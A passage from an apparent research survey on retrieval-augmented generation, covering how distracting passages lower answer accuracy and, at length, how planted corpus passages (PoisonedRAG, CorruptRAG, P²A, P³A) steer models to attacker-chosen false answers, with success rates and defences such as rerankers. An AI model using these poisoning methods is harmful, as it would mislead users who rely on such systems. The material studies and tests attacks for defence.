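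Amiraz and colleagues then trained two Llama models on hard distractors, using 800 questions with five passages each. Half of the prompts contained a relevant passage among highly distracting ones, and the other half contained only distractors. This training gave higher overall accuracy than training on ordinary retrieved or reranked passages in seven of eight combinations of model and test set. The largest gain over the next best method was 7.6 points.

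Most of the improvement came from prompts without any relevant passage. On Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 32.0 per cent of these correctly, compared with 21.0 per cent after training on ordinary retrieved passages. When a relevant passage was present, it did slightly worse than after ordinary training (59.8 compared with 62.4 per cent). The training target was always the correct answer, even if no passage contained it, so the model probably learned to answer from memory. This isn't a gain for operators who want the model to refuse when no passage is relevant.

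### Length against competing content

Adding passages lengthens the prompt and introduces text that resembles an answer, and most experiments change both at once. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) holds the length nearly constant. Each prompt contains one 50-word snippet with the answer. The hard condition adds the 19 snippets that BM25 ranks highest among those without the answer. The control keeps four of these and replaces the other 15 with low-ranked snippets from the same corpus. The table gives exact match, the percentage of outputs that equal the reference answer after minor clean-up.

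| Prompt | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer snippet alone | 52.5 | 51.5 |
| With 19 close distractors | 24.5 | 22.0 |
| With 4 close and 15 distant distractors | 30.5 | 26.5 |

The content of the other passages matters even at a fixed length. After the replacement, Phi-2 recovered 6.0 points (95 per cent interval 1.0 to 11.0). Qwen's gain of 4.5 points could be chance (−0.5 to 9.5), but the share of its outputs that contained the answer somewhere rose by 9.0 points (2.5 to 15.5).

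The size of this effect is less clear. The replacement restored only 6 of the 28 points that Phi-2 had lost. The other 22 may not all be due to length, because the control still contained four close distractors and no condition had 19 distant ones. The result also depends on snippet size, since Qwen's recovery on exact match disappeared when snippets had 80 words instead of 50. Both models are small, and all the questions come from one dataset.

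Those four remaining distractors could have a large effect, because the first few seem to cause most of the harm. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) filled prompts to a fixed length of up to 128,000 tokens and varied the share of distractors that were hard. The rest were either repeated filler sentences or random Wikipedia passages. With filler, 58 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's total drop in accuracy on Natural Questions occurred as the hard share rose from 0 to 10 per cent. If each hard distractor did equal harm, that figure would be 10 per cent.

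Their explanation comes from attention, the mechanism by which a model weights the earlier text when it produces the next token. The weights add up to 1, and each token's weight is proportional to the exponential of a relevance score. A token with a modestly higher score therefore gets far more weight. If p is the hard share, Gao and colleagues approximate the attention on the right passage as

α(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

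If all the distractors were weak, their combined weight relative to the right passage would be a, and if all were hard, it would be b. The instruction and the question contribute c. In the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that locate relevant text, a token from a hard distractor carried on average about 340 times the weight of a filler token, so b is roughly 340a.

At p = 0.1, the distractor terms add up to 0.9a + 34a = 34.9a, compared with a at the start. In a long prompt these terms dominate, so attention on the right passage falls to about 3 per cent of its initial value. Replacing all the remaining filler with hard distractors lowers it only to 0.3 per cent. Accuracy doesn't follow attention that closely, as the 58 per cent shows, but the curve has the same general shape.

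Prompt length itself also affects accuracy. Gao and colleagues shortened prompts from 131,000 tokens in two series. In the first, 80 per cent of the distractors were hard at the start, and they removed only hard ones. In the second, 20 per cent were hard at the start, and they removed only random ones. Accuracy improved by nearly the same amount in both series until 47,000 tokens remained. The first series pulled ahead only at 27,000 tokens, when its share of hard distractors had fallen to 3 per cent. A filter that removes half of the hard distractors may therefore help mainly by shortening the prompt.

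*UTILMEM* (2026), which tests models on records of long conversations, supports the same conclusion. When the prompt contained all the necessary evidence, the first few distracting conversations caused most of the decline in accuracy, and those beyond about ten had little further effect. Similar conversations lowered accuracy faster than unrelated ones, whatever the size of the generator.

### Newer and larger models

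Most of these experiments use small models, and larger ones behave differently. In *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context*, Shim, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared fixed values of k for five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and four commercial ones (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The models had to find a fact in documents of about 128,000 tokens. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

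| Passages in the prompt | Open models | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 | 31.5 |
| 5 | 60.1 | 61.7 |
| 10 | 66.9 | 70.8 |
| 25 | 71.3 | 80.0 |
| 50 | 67.9 | 80.3 |
| The whole text | 56.2 | 88.0 |

With one passage, the open and commercial models do equally well. The open models peak at 25 passages and then lose 15 points when given the whole text, whereas the commercial models do best with the whole text. The open models still show the rise and fall that Jin and colleagues described, but the commercial models hardly show it on this task.

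Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, extended the range of k to 200 for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each of their 50 questions needs two to four facts from different news articles, and the retriever searches all 609 articles. The second column gives the percentage of questions for which the retriever found every required fact, and the others give the percentage of correct answers.

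| k | All facts retrieved | GPT-5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 58 | 24 | 38 |
| 10 | 28 | 60 | 36 | 44 |
| 25 | 44 | 70 | 38 | 50 |
| 50 | 58 | 72 | 56 | 58 |
| 100 | 64 | 74 | 58 | 58 |
| 200 | 90 | 78 | 68 | 70 |

Accuracy never fell from one row to the next. These models may still be vulnerable to distractors, because recall was still rising steeply, and even the older models mostly kept improving when that happened. Retrieval is harder for questions that need several facts. On the full set of 2,255 questions, the top ten passages included at least one required fact for 82 per cent of questions, but every required fact for only 19 per cent. GPT-5 answered 58 per cent correctly at k = 4, when it had the complete evidence for only 14 per cent, so many of its correct answers must have come from partial evidence, memory or guessing.

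When the models also had to cite the lines that supported their answers, the share of correct answers with complete citations tended to fall as k grew. For GPT-5 it fell from 34 per cent at k = 4 to 22 per cent at k = 200. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to models losing track of which passage they had used, but the scoring may also have contributed. At k = 4 the retriever found every required fact for only 14 per cent of questions, so GPT-5 could not have scored 34 per cent if it had to cite them all. Apparently only the retrieved facts counted, so a larger k also required the model to cite more lines.

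In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) removed text instead of adding it, cutting prompts to a quarter of their length while keeping every sentence the task required. On BABILong, which hides simple facts in the prose of old books, the score of Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 0.196 to 0.279 and that of Sonnet 4.6 from 0.325 to 0.429. The scores of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 hardly changed. GPT-5.5 already scored 0.933, which left little room to improve, but Opus 4.7 scored 0.725, so something other than the surplus text probably limited it. When Arjmandi cut the middle of the prompt regardless of content, GPT-5.5's score fell by 0.613, because this usually removed the necessary facts. For the strongest models, losing evidence lowers accuracy far more than keeping irrelevant prose. But book prose is an easy kind of distractor, so the test is weak evidence about distractors that closely resemble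 the relevant text.

*MUDDLE* does use close ones. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, took 270 questions about long documents and added two or four other documents, either on the same topic or chosen at random, of roughly equal length. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Added documents | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
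| Two random | 76.7 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| Two on the same topic | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| Four random | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Four on the same topic | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |

For gpt-5-mini, documents on the same topic reduced accuracy more than random ones, and the difference is statistically significant when the results for both amounts are pooled. Gemini's accuracy barely changed with either kind, and Grok's dropped clearly only with four documents on the same topic. Luo and colleagues call the effect small and directional. They ran each condition once, and the documents on the same topic made the prompts slightly longer. Both limitations matter when the differences are a few points. A loss of about 6 points from four whole documents is small compared with the 28 points Phi-2 lost from 19 snippets, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

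Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, report that GPT-4o became less accurate as prompts grew longer, but they had very little data. They hid a fact and several similarly worded decoys among sentences from a novel. GPT-4o found the fact in ten of ten trials with 100 surrounding sentences, and in eight of ten at each of 300, 500 and 1,000. If length had no effect and the six failures fell at random across the forty trials, none would fall among the ten shortest prompts about 15 per cent of the time. The result also fits their theory poorly, because the theory predicts a decline towards chance and accuracy stayed at 80 per cent.

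Their second experiment is more informative because it kept the prompt at 300 records, about 20,000 tokens, and changed only the other records. Claude Sonnet 4 answered every question correctly when the other records were unrelated, but 88.9 per cent when they all followed the same template as the right one, a drop of 11.1 points (interval 2.8 to 22.2). Records about people with the same surname did not lower this model's accuracy.

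Whether retrieval or reading causes more errors probably depends on the questions. Banerjee and colleagues mainly blame retrieval for errors on questions that combine several facts. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) examined failures of two models that could search and reason at length. In the cases its reviewers checked, more errors arose after retrieval than before or during it. When facts change quickly, outdated passages remain and look very much like current answers. Outdated passages mixed with other kinds of distractor were harder for the models than outdated passages alone.

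### Learning how much to retrieve

If the best k varies with the model and the question, a system could try to learn it. Shim and colleagues' method, LDAR, uses a small neural network that takes only the passages' similarity scores as input, not their text. For each question, the network sets a lower and an upper limit in the ranking, and the system retrieves everything in between. It can therefore leave out the highest-scoring passages, which a similarity cut-off never does. Training rewards the network when the generator answers correctly, so the network adapts to that generator. A version that selected each passage separately had too many combinations to explore and ended up selecting nearly every passage.

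On the fact-finding task, LDAR scored 77.3 per cent with the open models, using about a fifth of the full text, and 90.5 per cent with the commercial models, using half. Both scores are higher than those for any fixed k in the table above. The advantage was smaller on other datasets when LDAR was not retrained. With the commercial models, it scored 81.8 per cent on HotpotQA, compared with 78.0 for the whole text, and 61.0 on Natural Questions, compared with 59.0. LDAR must be trained separately for each new generator, using questions with known answers.

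LDAR did worse on questions whose answers weren't in the documents, where the model should have declined to answer. With the longer documents, the open models correctly declined in 64.3 per cent of cases and the commercial ones in 65.9 per cent. With only the top passage, the rates were 84.9 and 83.7 per cent. Shim and colleagues left this task out of training because a network rewarded for refusals learned to cause them by retrieving nothing or irrelevant passages.

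On the same task, a large k has a drawback that doesn't appear in the other results for commercial models. When these models received the whole text instead of one passage, their accuracy on answerable questions rose from 31.5 to 88.0 per cent, but their rate of correct refusals fell from 83.7 to 58.4 per cent. The best number of passages therefore also depends on how often users ask about something the corpus doesn't contain.

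## How planted passages reach the model

Distractors enter a prompt by accident because they resemble an answer closely enough for the retriever to select them. An attacker can deliberately write a passage to be selected in the same way, and can also choose the answer it leads the generator to give.

### Two conditions

Zou and colleagues derived two conditions for a planted passage to produce the attacker's chosen answer. The retrieval condition is that the passage is among the k passages selected for the target question. The generation condition is that the generator gives the attacker's answer when this passage is the only one in the prompt.

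The retrieval condition is necessary because a passage outside the prompt can't affect the answer. The attacker needs the passage to work alongside whatever else the retriever finds, but can't see those other passages. As a practical substitute, the generation condition requires the passage to work alone, on the assumption that this makes it more likely to work with others.

The two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would score very high on similarity but support no answer. A false article might lead the generator to the false answer if retrieved, yet rank below legitimate passages because its wording is further from the question. PoisonedRAG therefore builds each passage from two parts, one that resembles the question and one that supports the false answer.

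### What PoisonedRAG achieved

Zou and colleagues took 100 factual questions from each of three datasets and had GPT-4 propose a wrong answer to each. They planted five passages per question and set the retriever to return five (k = 5). The corpus for one of the datasets, Natural Questions, held 2.68 million genuine passages. The simulated attacker could not read the corpus or query the generator, and in the black-box version had no access to the retriever either.

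With PaLM 2 as the generator, the black-box attack succeeded on 97 per cent of target questions in Natural Questions, 99 per cent in HotpotQA and 91 per cent in MS MARCO, a set of Bing search queries. Across eight generators, success on Natural Questions ranged from 88 to 97 per cent. Access to the retriever's parameters made little difference for PaLM 2, with success rates of 97, 94 and 90 per cent on the three datasets respectively.

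In these tests, five planted passages could fill all five places in the prompt. On Natural Questions the planted share averaged 96 per cent, so the prompt usually contained no genuine passage. The result shows that models give a false answer when they have little or no other evidence, but not that five planted passages can outweigh genuine evidence in the same prompt.

The size of the corpus matters little, because a planted passage competes only with the genuine passages closest to one question. On a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack still succeeded on 95 per cent of the Natural Questions targets. Among 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, planted passages affected retrieval for 0.3 per cent and changed none of the answers in the black-box version, so an operator who monitors average accuracy would probably not notice the attack.

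### Meeting one condition alone

Zou and colleagues compared PoisonedRAG with texts that meet only one condition. The table gives their results on Natural Questions, in per cent.

| Planted text | Condition it aims at | Planted share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question itself | Retrieval | 100 | 3 |
| Meaningless text tuned to the retriever | Retrieval | 99 | 1 |
| Text tuned to force an answer from a generator | Generation | 0 | 2 |
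| False article without the part for retrieval | Generation | 48 | 69 |
| Instruction that includes the question | Both | 73 | 62 |
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | Both | 96 | 97 |

The texts in the first two rows fill nearly the whole prompt but almost never produce the attacker's answer. They also serve as a control, showing that the generator rarely gives that answer on its own when genuine evidence is missing.

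The false article did much better than the other texts aimed at one condition, because an article about a question's subject already resembles the question. On HotpotQA, these articles had a planted share of 99 per cent and succeeded every time, so the part written for retrieval was unnecessary there. On MS MARCO, their planted share was only 36 per cent and their success rate 57 per cent. Adding text written for retrieval therefore helps mainly where genuine passages also closely match the question. Elsewhere, ordinary misinformation on the right subject may be retrieved without it.

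Switching from the dot product to cosine similarity had little effect on the black-box attack. Its success rate went from 97 to 99 per cent on Natural Questions, from 99 to 100 on HotpotQA and from 91 to 93 on MS MARCO. The switch had a clearer effect on the attack tuned to the retriever on MS MARCO, where success fell from 90 to 83 per cent and the share of retrieved passages that were planted fell from 94 to 76. The dot product also depends on the length of the embedding vectors, so an attacker who knows the retriever has a second way to raise the score.

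### One planted passage against four honest ones

In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack can succeed when honest passages outnumber planted ones. They limited the attacker to one passage per question, so with k = 5, at least four of the retrieved passages are honest. This makes the generation condition harder to meet, because the planted passage has to influence the model's answer more than the honest ones do. In their attack, CorruptRAG, the planted passage presents the correct answer as out of date. In a second version, a language model rewrites the passage as ordinary prose.

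With a single planted passage, the success rate splits neatly between the two conditions. Let r be the share of questions for which the retriever selects the passage, g the success rate when it does, and b the rate at which the attacker's answer appears otherwise:

success = r · g + (1 − r) · b

If b is close to zero, g is roughly the success rate divided by r. The last column of the table gives this estimate for Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, in per cent.

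| Single planted passage | Retrieved (r) | Success | Success when retrieved (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 99 | 69 | 70 |
| Instruction to give the answer | 90 | 85 | 94 |
| CorruptRAG, plain | 98 | 97 | 99 |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 98 | 95 | 97 |

The retriever selected the PoisonedRAG passage as reliably as the CorruptRAG ones, so nearly all of the difference between the attacks arose in the generator. The attacks succeeded somewhat less often against GPT-4o than against GPT-4o-mini. Against GPT-4o, the plain version of CorruptRAG succeeded 89 per cent of the time and PoisonedRAG 52 per cent.

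Even the simpler PoisonedRAG passage usually led the model to the attacker's answer when the other four passages were genuine. One reason is that a genuine passage may not contain the answer. Zhang and colleagues had a model judge the top five passages retrieved for each of 50 Natural Questions queries, with no attack. For most queries, it judged fewer than three of the five relevant. A planted passage may therefore compete with only one or two relevant passages, with distractors making up the rest.

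An attack that needs only one planted passage weakens defences that count on an honest majority. If a system generates a separate answer from each passage and takes the most common one, it needs two genuine passages with the correct answer to outvote one planted passage, and some questions don't have two. A filter that looks for groups of suspiciously similar passages finds no group when only one is planted. If the generator reads all the passages together, there is no vote, and one passage can discredit the rest. When Zhang and colleagues added more text with the correct answer, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 69 to 14 per cent, but that of the plain version of CorruptRAG fell only from 97 to 80 per cent.

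CorruptRAG requires the attacker to know the correct answer in advance. This is easy for public facts, but for a company's internal files, the attacker would need access to the files or to the system's answers.

### What a reranker removes and what survives

The experiments described so far sent the retriever's top passages straight to the generator. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that wrote *RAGStress*, added a reranker that reduced 100 candidate passages to five. They planted five passages for each of 500 questions per dataset. The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B as the generator and MiniLM, a small language model, as the reranker. The last two rows show new attacks they designed with rerankers in mind.

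| Planted text | No reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to give the answer | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| CorruptRAG, plain | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 85.0% | 27.2% |
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| False article without the part for retrieval | 37.0% | 27.6% |
| P²A, no access to the reranker | 91.8% | 63.0% |
| P³A, tuned to the reranker | 82.2% | 72.2% |

The reranker stopped almost all of the instructions and the plain CorruptRAG passages, but hardly affected the false articles, which had been the weakest attack without it. A reranker learns to recognise text that answers a question, whether or not the answer is true, so it ranks oddly structured passages lower than fluent false answers. Rewriting the CorruptRAG passages as ordinary prose also helped them get past the reranker.

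Two details of the set-up favoured the defence. Yang and colleagues trained the reranker further on unmanipulated material from the same datasets. They also appended the target question to every candidate before reranking, so planted passages lost the advantage of resembling it. The figures reflect both steps, so a ready-made reranker used without the appended question might remove fewer planted passages.

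P²A plants fluent passages that state the false answer directly, and needs no access to the system. P³A starts from the same passages and changes about 1 per cent of the characters to raise the reranker's score. On HotpotQA, with 100 candidates, P³A succeeded on 72.8 per cent of questions and P²A on 73.2 per cent, so knowing the reranker did not help. It did help on MS MARCO, where P³A succeeded on 53.0 per cent and P²A on 40.6 per cent. Passages tuned to MiniLM on HotpotQA still succeeded on 65.8 per cent of questions when the system used a different reranker, ELECTRA.

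A larger candidate pool includes more genuine passages to compete with the planted ones, but how much this helps depends on the corpus. When the pool grew from 40 to 100, P²A's success rate fell from 76.4 to 63.0 per cent on Natural Questions, but only from 76.2 to 73.2 on HotpotQA. With a single planted passage per question, P³A still succeeded on 58.6 per cent of the Natural Questions targets and 31.6 per cent of those from MS MARCO.

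The small generators in this study probably inflate the success rates. Even without an attack, the system with the reranker answered only 37.4 per cent of the Natural Questions set correctly, so it often had little good evidence to counter a false passage. P²A succeeded on 67.8 per cent of these questions with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and on 46.8 per cent with the 14-billion-parameter version. P³A may also be easier to spot than its small number of edits suggests. Yang and colleagues describe its passages as natural and readable, but the examples they print each contain several garbled words.

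### How far the results carry over

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They ran thirteen attacks under common conditions, with GPT-4o-mini as the default generator, cosine similarity and k = 5. They kept only questions to which the clean system didn't already give the attacker's answer. Some of them also designed CorruptRAG, so the benchmark isn't an independent test of that attack. However, CorruptRAG was also stronger than PoisonedRAG in the reranker study when the system had no reranker.

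In the benchmark, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62 per cent of the Natural Questions targets, down from the original 97. Its planted share was still 96 per cent, so the drop came from the generation condition. Much of the drop was due to the model that wrote the false text. When GPT-4.1 wrote the passages instead of GPT-4o-mini, the success rate against the same generator rose to 84 per cent. The rate was also 84 per cent when GPT-4.1 was both the writer and the generator, so using a better model as the generator did not reduce the attack's success in this test.

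The attacks succeeded much less often when the corpus contained more correct passages. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell to 11 per cent with five extra passages per target question and 3 per cent with thirty. The rewritten CorruptRAG held up better, falling from 88 per cent to 50 with five and 20 with thirty. However, the added passages began with the target question, which helped them rank highly, and a real operator doesn't know which questions an attacker will choose. The test supports having several good sources on a subject, but the size of the effect is specific to passages written for the purpose.

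This harder setting also changes the conclusion about similarity scores. With five extra correct passages per question, the plain version of CorruptRAG succeeded on 13 per cent of questions under cosine similarity and 46 per cent under the dot product. The planted share rose from 7 to 34 per cent, so the difference arose in retrieval. The choice between the two scores therefore matters when many other passages score close to the planted one, though it may not when few do.

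Zhang and colleagues also took passages written for standard RAG and planted them in more elaborate systems. These are success rates on the original Natural Questions corpus, in per cent:

| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 62 | 88 |
| SuRe, which compares summaries for several candidate answers | 48 | 63 |
| Adaptive-RAG, which first decides whether a question needs retrieval | 55 | 83 |
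| IRCoT, which alternates retrieval and reasoning | 60 | 87 |
| RQ-RAG, which splits and clarifies the question | 70 | 73 |
| FLARE, which retrieves only when the model is unsure | 11 | 12 |

Most of these designs still base the answer on whatever they retrieve, so the planted passages still work. FLARE avoids the attack by answering from the model's own knowledge when it can, but this also makes it miss useful evidence. When the corpus held thirty extra correct passages per question, FLARE answered 77 per cent of questions correctly under the PoisonedRAG attack, while standard RAG answered 89 per cent correctly.

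Conversations reduce the attacks' success because the search no longer uses the target question's exact wording. When a model rewrote the last question of simulated five-turn dialogues before retrieval, PoisonedRAG's planted share fell to 65 per cent and its success rate to 44 per cent. An adapted version succeeded on 81 per cent of 50 questions with GPT-4o-mini in a system that retrieves pairs of images and text.

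The results for agents are harder to interpret. In the benchmark, an adapted PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 25 per cent of questions with GPT-4o and 67 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The attacker stored the target question's own embedding as the search key for the planted entry, which largely ensures that the entry is retrieved. The questions also have yes-or-no answers, so any mistake matches the attacker's answer, even if the attack did not cause it. Zou and colleagues had earlier tested an agent that searched a corpus in several steps. Their black-box attack succeeded on 72 per cent of target questions from Natural Questions, 58 per cent from HotpotQA and 52 per cent from MS MARCO.

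### How realistic the attacks are

All of these experiments put the planted text directly into the corpus. A real attacker has to get it past editors, crawlers and any checks on new documents. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia documents, and their attack needs only a few short passages. However, an indexing program may join an inserted sentence to the surrounding text, which would change its embedding. An insider who can add whole files to a company's store faces fewer of these obstacles.

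The attacker must also anticipate the question, though not its exact wording. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase each question before retrieval, the black-box attack's success rate fell from 97 to 87 per cent on Natural Questions and from 91 to 79 per cent on MS MARCO. In a similar test on Natural Questions, the success rate of the plain version of CorruptRAG fell from 97 to 91 per cent. It is easy to predict what people will ask about a popular topic or a well-known company, but much harder to predict a question that one employee asks once.

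The generators are older or smaller than today's leading models. PoisonedRAG's main results come from PaLM 2 and models of the GPT-4 generation, and the newest models in the benchmark date from early 2025. A better generator affects only the generation condition, because the retriever selects the same passages whichever model receives them. The attack success rates also combine questions the generator could have answered from memory with questions it couldn't. More recent commercial models resist fairly well on the first kind, as the misleading rates measured by Zhou and colleagues showed.

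A model that resists attacks in one system may not resist them in another. In the benchmark's comparison of ten generators on Natural Questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted the attacks markedly better than the other models. In the agent test, however, the adapted PoisonedRAG attack succeeded against it on 47 per cent of questions, a higher rate than against GPT-4o.

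## How the number of passages affects an attack

Most of the attacks described so far planted up to five passages per question in a system that retrieved five. Zou and colleagues varied the number of retrieved passages, k, and found that PoisonedRAG succeeds less often once k exceeds the number of planted passages. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, found that a larger k makes planted text more likely to reach the generator. These findings can both be true, because a larger k may admit another planted passage but also adds unmanipulated text around it.

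### Exposure and planted share

A question is exposed if at least one planted passage is among the top k. Exposure can't fall as k grows, because the longer list still contains everything in the shorter one. The planted share, which is the number of planted passages in the prompt divided by k, can go either way. If an attacker plants N passages and all of them outrank every honest passage, then

planted share = min(N, k) / k

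If the N planted passages rank highest, they make up 100 per cent of the k retrieved passages until k exceeds N, and then their share falls as N/k. If they rank lower, their share is the number of planted passages in the top k, divided by k. This share rises whenever k reaches the rank of another planted passage and falls in between. The table gives the share in per cent for three cases.

| k | Five planted, ranks 1 to 5 | One planted, rank 1 | One planted, rank 4 |
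|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 33 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

In the last column, raising k from 3 to 5 brings the planted passage into the prompt. Raising k further to 20 cuts its share of the retrieved passages from a fifth to a twentieth.

An experiment averages over many questions, on which the planted passages have different ranks. Let P(n, k) be the proportion of questions for which exactly n planted passages are in the top k, and let g(n, k) be how often the model then gives the attacker's answer. The attack success rate is

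success(k) = Σ P(n, k) · g(n, k), summed over n from 0 to N

When a system retrieves more passages, the model is likely to receive more of the attacker's planted passages, which helps the attacker. But for a fixed number of planted passages, retrieving more passages probably lowers the attack's chance of success, because the planted ones have more competition.

An invented example shows how the two effects combine for a single planted passage. Suppose the retriever selects the passage for 50 per cent of questions at k = 2, 80 per cent at k = 5 and 95 per cent at k = 20, and the model gives the attacker's answer in 80, 65 and 45 per cent of those cases, and never otherwise. The attack then succeeds for 40 per cent of questions at k = 2, 52 per cent at k = 5 and about 43 per cent at k = 20. Researchers could therefore conclude that retrieving more passages is dangerous if they tested only k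 = 2 and k = 5, or that it protects the system if they tested only k = 5 and k = 20.

### Five planted passages in a longer prompt

PoisonedRAG matches the first column of the table. With five planted passages per question, Zou and colleagues found that the attack's success was high for every k up to 5 and fell at larger k. The retriever still found almost all of the planted passages at larger k, so the fall came from the added unmanipulated text. When they fixed k at 5 and varied the number of planted passages, N, success rose until N reached 5 and then levelled off, because a prompt with room for only five passages can't hold a sixth planted one.

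In a test of a large k as a defence, raising the number of retrieved passages from k = 5 to k = 50 reduced the black-box attack's success rate on the HotpotQA questions from 99 to 41 per cent. The version tuned to the retriever succeeded on 43 per cent at k = 50. Success fell much less than the share of planted passages, which made up about a tenth of the prompt at k = 50.

A further test explains part of this. Zou and colleagues kept k at 5 and controlled how many of the five passages were planted. These are the success rates of the black-box attack, in per cent:

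| Planted passages out of five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54 | 44 |
| 2 | 76 | 64 | 65 |
| 3 | 84 | 78 | 84 |
| 4 | 90 | 88 | 93 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

Attacks with one planted passage in five succeeded more than twice as often as the roughly 20 per cent expected if success were proportional to the planted share. Each later planted passage added less than the first. Reducing the number of planted passages from five in five to one in five therefore cuts the attack's success rate by only about half.

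The scoring counts any appearance of the attacker's string as a success. This probably inflates the rates for prompts that mix planted passages with others, because a model that reads conflicting passages is more likely to mention both answers. Zou and colleagues checked the string matching by hand and found close agreement, but they used five planted passages at k = 5, when the prompt usually contained no other passages.

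*Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) tested PoisonedRAG passages on Llama-3-8B at k = 5, using both string matching and a second model to judge the answers. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the attacker's string appeared in 60 answers with one planted passage and in 96 with five. The second model judged that only 35 of the answers to the one-passage attack endorsed the false claim, and was uncertain about another 9. On Natural Questions, the count for one passage was 64 by string matching and 42 by the second model's judgement. Some of the string matches on HotpotQA also had nothing to do with the attack. A cautionary instruction removed a net 13 matches from the answers to clean prompts, so at least 13 of those answers must have contained the attacker's string without a planted passage. The 41 per cent at k = 50 also comes from string matching and may be too high for the same reasons.

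The scoring method matters less when planted passages fill the prompt. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026; not the group that tested Gemini with manipulated passages) repeated PoisonedRAG on the full corpora with three open models. It counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the false claim and not the correct one. With five planted passages at k = 5 and no defence, the black-box attack still succeeded on 89 to 91 per cent of the HotpotQA questions.

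The researchers also tested an attack of their own at k = 5, varying the number of planted passages. When every planted passage directly supported the false answer, the average success rate across one undefended system and eight defended ones rose from 45.5 per cent with two passages to 57.4 per cent with five. Replacing one of them with a passage that cast doubt on the evidence for the correct answer added between 6 and 7 percentage points at every number tested. The total number of planted passages was unchanged, so their content matters as well as their number.

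All of this assumes that planted passages rank near the top. According to *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026), existing attacks lose much of their effect in systems that split documents into smaller passages and rerank them, because attackers optimised the text as a whole document. When planted text falls in the ranking, the relevant column of the share table shifts from the first towards the last, where a larger k can help the attacker. The paper also presents an attack designed for such systems, and this attack regains much of the lost success.

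### One planted passage at small k

Pereira and colleagues studied a narrower range of k but varied many other settings. They tested 432 configurations, covering every combination of two datasets, three retrievers, three values of k (2, 3 and 5), two passage lengths, two amounts of overlap between passages, two generators and three arrangements of databases. They used 100 pairs of similar questions from HotpotQA and MS MARCO. For each question, they used a program to write a planted passage that opened with the question and the false answer and continued in the style of an encyclopedia.

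Pereira and colleagues then fitted a linear regression, which estimates how much each setting changes an outcome on average. The reference configuration uses BM25, HotpotQA, k = 2, the generator Llama 4 Scout and one database, which contains the planted passages. The table gives the coefficients in percentage points. They list only the five strongest coefficients for each outcome, so the other entries are upper limits on the size of the effect in either direction.

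| Change from the reference | Exposure | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| k = 3 | +4.2 | at most 4.4 |
| k = 5 | +9.2 | at most 4.4 |
| Embedding retriever | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| Graph retriever, which follows links between documents | −17.0 | −14.3 |
| MS MARCO | −10.3 | at most 4.4 |
| Generator gpt-oss-120b | at most 4.0 | +16.9 |
| Second database added, clean | at most 4.0 | −4.4 |
| Planted passages in the second database too | at most 4.0 | +6.2 |

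Retrieving five passages instead of two raised exposure by 9.2 points but changed the success rate by no more than 4.4 points. Dilution could explain the difference, since a single planted passage is one of five rather than one of two. With five passages, the models also declined to answer less often, by 5.4 points, which gives both correct and false answers more chances to appear.

The average could also be small because some effects cancel out others. A second regression allowed the effect of each setting to depend on the others. The average absolute coefficient was 15.5 points for the combination of dataset and retriever, 13.4 for dataset, retriever and k, and 5.6 for retriever and k. These averages show that the settings interact, but not how strongly, because random variation can't cancel out when signs are ignored. The study also gives no margins of error for the coefficients. Attack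 success often rose with k when retrieval was weak, as with BM25. It rose less when the retriever was stronger and the dataset supplied better competing evidence. On HotpotQA, the retrievers found the planted passage for nearly every question at the larger values of k, so exposure had little room to grow.

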